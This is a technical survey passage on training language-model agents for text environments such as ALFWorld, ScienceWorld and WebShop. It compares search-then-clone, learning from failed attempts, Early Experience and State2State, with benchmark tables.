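The game CoinCollector shows why returning to a saved point matters. The player moves through connected rooms and earns a single reward for picking up a coin at least 30 commands from the start. Choosing randomly among the five commands would produce one particular sequence of 30 about once in 10²¹ attempts. With a save point after every correct command, finding the same sequence would take about five tries per command, or 150 in all. The real games are harder because many rooms lead nowhere. Go-Explore needed about 205,000 steps on average, while two reinforcement learning methods with a bonus for visiting new places needed over 500,000. Go-Explore also found the shortest route of 30 commands, while the other methods' routes averaged 39 and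 42.

A recorded route solves only one game, so Madotto and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the best routes their search had found in many cooking games. They report that the network generalised better to new games than existing methods. The search needed a list of valid commands to choose from, but through cloning the network learned to write commands without one.

Many environments don't let an agent jump back to an earlier situation. The method in *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (2022) handles this by alternating between the two kinds of learning. The agent imitates its highest-scoring past attempts to return to the edge of what it has explored, then switches to a policy that explores from there.

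Wang and Jansen compared a model that cloned routes their program had found with one that cloned correct playthroughs. Across three simple games, the first scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and the second scored 0.72. The reinforcement learning network DRRN scored 0.26, but it lacked the pretraining the other two models had. The gap between the two cloning models was almost zero in a tidying game and largest in a sorting game, where they scored 0.59 and 0.72.

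Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical. Wang and Jansen's program tries every sequence of commands up to the next reward, and with 500 valid commands per step, there are 125 million possible sequences of three commands. This method would be far from feasible in ScienceWorld. A pretrained language model can narrow the search by proposing sensible commands, which is one reason to let the model explore and then train it to imitate its own successful attempts.

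### Is copying one's own successes reinforcement learning?

Kruengkrai and Yoshino point out that copying an agent's own successes can be the same as following a policy gradient. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, a policy gradient without a baseline weights every action in a successful attempt by 1 and every action in a failed attempt by 0, so its update is the same as cloning the successful attempts.

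In the kitchen with two pears, copying only the successes changes the logits by the same expected amounts as the policy gradient with a baseline, which also uses the failures. When only successes are copied, a failed attempt at the cupboard has no direct effect on the logits, but each success elsewhere lowers the cupboard's logit by more than it would with the baseline.

In this case, the failures add precision. For a single attempt, the change in the cupboard's logit has a standard deviation of 0.29 without the baseline and 0.10 with it. An agent that copies only its successes therefore needs about nine times as many attempts to estimate that change equally well.

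The equivalence holds only if the successes come from the current model, the model trains on all of them, and it takes only a small step before collecting new attempts. In practice, developers often keep one success per task and train on it several times. The data then no longer match what the model would do, and they include no failures to correct it when it overfits to an accidental detail. This may be why Chen and colleagues' models forgot a lot when trained on a fixed set of their own correct answers but little when they kept generating new ones.

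### Learning from failed attempts

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, use failures directly. They clone an agent, run it once on each training task, and pair its attempt with the expert's whenever the two earned different rewards. The agent then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))])

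Here π₀ is the model before this round of training, π is the model in training, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the better attempt gains probability relative to the worse one. The table shows average rewards, multiplied by 100, for a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms |
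|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Cloning, with own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Cloning, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| Cloning, then pairs | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

Adding successful attempts helped little, but learning from pairs helped everywhere, most of all on new variations of ScienceWorld tasks. Two other base models also improved in WebShop and ScienceWorld. The poor PPO results were probably due to this set-up, since Zhang and colleagues' cloned models later reached over 90% in ALFWorld with GRPO.

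Some of the improvement may come from starting with a weak clone. Kruengkrai and Yoshino trained the much smaller GPT-2 to imitate all the demonstrations from the same ScienceWorld training tasks, and it scored 61.8 on new variations without learning from any failures. Song and colleagues' clone scored 8.8 points lower than this, and their final agent scored 3.2 points higher.

Training on pairs of single actions seems to be less reliable than training on pairs of whole attempts. Zhang and colleagues trained a cloned model to prefer the expert's action to other actions at the same step. Its success rate peaked at 53.1% in WebShop, up from 47.3%, and at 82.8% in ALFWorld, up from 80.5%, but training collapsed within tens of steps. The method uses no reward, so it has no way to check whether the rejected action was worse. It would teach the agent in the pear kitchen to avoid the counter, even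 though there is a pear on it.

Successful attempts contain mistakes too, such as the failed command to cool the pear from across the room. Kruengkrai and Yoshino give such commands a weight of zero but leave them in the history, so the model learns what to do after them without learning to repeat them.

They also make new training examples by inserting commands from a failed attempt into a successful one with the same goal. Each inserted command gets the reply "Nothing happens", even if it would have worked in that room, and again has a weight of zero. The table shows GPT-2's success rates in ALFWorld, averaged over five runs. The last column shows results for goals written by people, which include verbs and nouns absent from training.

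| Training after the warm start | Familiar rooms | New rooms | New rooms, human-written goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy own successes | 76% | 68% | 37% |
| Delete failed commands | 79% | 74% | 45% |
| Keep failed commands with a weight of zero | 82% | 76% | 44% |
| The same, then further training on successes | 85% | 76% | 48% |
| The same, then further training with inserted failures | 87% | 78% | 55% |

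Most of the benefit in new rooms came from not training the model to copy failed commands. Deleting those commands worked almost as well as keeping them in the history. The inserted failures helped most with unfamiliar wording. When the model instead learned to copy whole failed attempts, success in new rooms fell to 61%, so failures helped only when the model didn't learn to imitate them.

In ScienceWorld, the whole method scored only 1.9 points higher on new variations than copying successful attempts did. Successful attempts there contained fewer failed commands. The method also relies on a fixed error message, which a shop or a real computer may not provide.

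### Trying other actions along the expert's path

Zhang and colleagues' method, Early Experience, needs demonstrations but no reward. At each step of a demonstration, the agent tries several actions the expert didn't take and records what happens. At the first step in the pear kitchen, for example, it might open the cupboard and look inside the fridge as well as taking the expert's action. The method's two variants use these results differently.

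In implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the environment's reply s′ after taking action a in state s:

L = − Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

The model first learns to predict the environment's replies, which ordinary cloning uses only as input. This teaches it, for example, what a website does with an invalid date. Training then continues from the same weights, with the usual cloning of the demonstrations.

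In self-reflection, the model reads the results of the expert's action and of the alternatives, and writes an explanation c of why the expert's choice was better. It then learns to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action a:

L = − Σ log p(c, a | s)

In WebShop, an explanation might be that a $30 shirt exceeds a $20 budget. The aim is to teach a rule that also applies to other products.

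Zhang and colleagues tested both variants in eight environments with three models each, using the same number of training updates as for cloning. Early Experience beat cloning in all 48 comparisons, by an average of 5.0 points for world modelling and 6.5 for self-reflection. The table shows the results for Llama 8B.

| Environment | Cloning | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
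| ScienceWorld | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (software tools) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (customer service) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, so an improvement of 3.6 points is six tasks. But their consistency across environments is hard to explain by chance. The gains also carried over to new rooms in ALFWorld, where Llama 8B's success rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1% with world modelling and to 72.7% with self-reflection.

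Explanations were useful only when the model writing them had seen the results of actions. When Llama 8B explained the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results, training on those explanations lowered its success rate by 22.3 points in WebShop and 6.3 in ALFWorld.

For world modelling in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the alternative actions were chosen at random from the list of valid commands rather than proposed by the model, so the improvement came from learning how the environment responds, not from correcting the agent's usual mistakes. The alternatives also go only one step off the expert's path, so they don't show how to recover from several mistakes in a row.

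Another weakness of self-reflection is that the model writes its explanation after seeing the results. In Zhang and colleagues' customer-service example, the explanation justifies looking up a customer by citing the ID that the lookup returned, which an agent couldn't know before acting. Choudhury and Sodhi found that corrections that relied too much on hidden information ruined their ALFWorld agent, so such explanations could do similar harm if they are common.

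### Does the advantage last after reinforcement learning?

Zhang and colleagues then trained the agents with GRPO in three of the environments. In WebShop, agents that had started with Early Experience finished at 90 to 92%, compared with 80 to 84% for those that had started with cloning. In ALFWorld, they finished at 97 to 99%, compared with 91 to 94%. Zhang and colleagues state that reinforcement learning never reversed the advantage, but it did on one set of search questions, where the cloned Qwen model scored 47.7, compared with 45.9 for world modelling and 46.5 for self-reflection.

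Lei and colleagues' experiments support the general idea of learning about an environment before its tasks, but not self-reflection in particular. In their tests, self-reflection did worse than ordinary cloning in three of four comparisons. With Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, it reached 71.2%, below the clone's 86.2% and the untrained model's 75.2%. One possible reason is that Qwen3 already reasons well before acting, and copying short explanations may have replaced better reasoning.

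The State2State method rewards an agent for reaching situations that a random program found. Training with it before ordinary GRPO improved the final result in both environments and for both models.

| Model and environment | GRPO | State2State, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 92.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 52.1% | 56.0% |

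State2State adds up to 80 training steps, so the comparison doesn't use equal computation. By itself, State2State raised Qwen3-4B's success in ALFWorld from 33.5% to 44.9%. The other three results changed by less than three points, and Qwen3-4B got slightly worse in ScienceWorld. The agent may learn how to manipulate objects without always learning which manipulations a task requires.

State2State training worked best between cloning and GRPO. In ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B reached 58.4% with cloning and GRPO alone, 60.5% with State2State before cloning, and 65.9% with State2State after cloning. Lei and colleagues suggest that cloning overwrites some of what the agent learned by exploring. But they also extended State2State training to 150 steps when it came after cloning, so the order may not explain the whole difference. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the agent solved about 60% with either order,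 compared with 52% without State2State.

### Which order suits which task?

The choice depends mostly on what the developer has available.

| Approach | Demonstrations | Reward | Can the agent return to earlier situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, then explore | A few dozen may be enough | Needed | Only to the start of a task |
| Search, then clone | None | Needed | Usually to any step |
| Pair failures with expert successes | One per training task | Needed | Only to the start of a task |
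| Early Experience | Needed | None | To every step of a demonstration |
| State2State, then GRPO | None | A text match, then a task reward | Only to the start of a task |

Cloning first makes most sense when a model rarely succeeds by itself and a program can check the result. The demonstrations only have to make success common enough that groups of rollouts contain some successes. Once they do, money may be better spent on more attempts than on more demonstrations, especially if people have to record the demonstrations. Kruengkrai and Yoshino's agent cloned its 42 demonstrations in five minutes on one graphics card, then explored for about two hours.

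Searching before cloning suits games and puzzles that run quickly, reset exactly and offer few commands at each step. It is also useful when the finished agent has to work without the list of valid commands available during training. The search should cover many versions of a task, because a route that wins one version may depend on a fact the agent couldn't have known.

Early Experience is the better option when demonstrations exist but success is hard to check, as on a website that accepts a form without confirming that every field is right. For ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues tried eight alternatives at each of 21,031 steps, or about 168,000 extra commands. Running them takes little compute in a text game. On a live booking site, trying alternatives could make real bookings, so a developer would first need a safe copy of the site.
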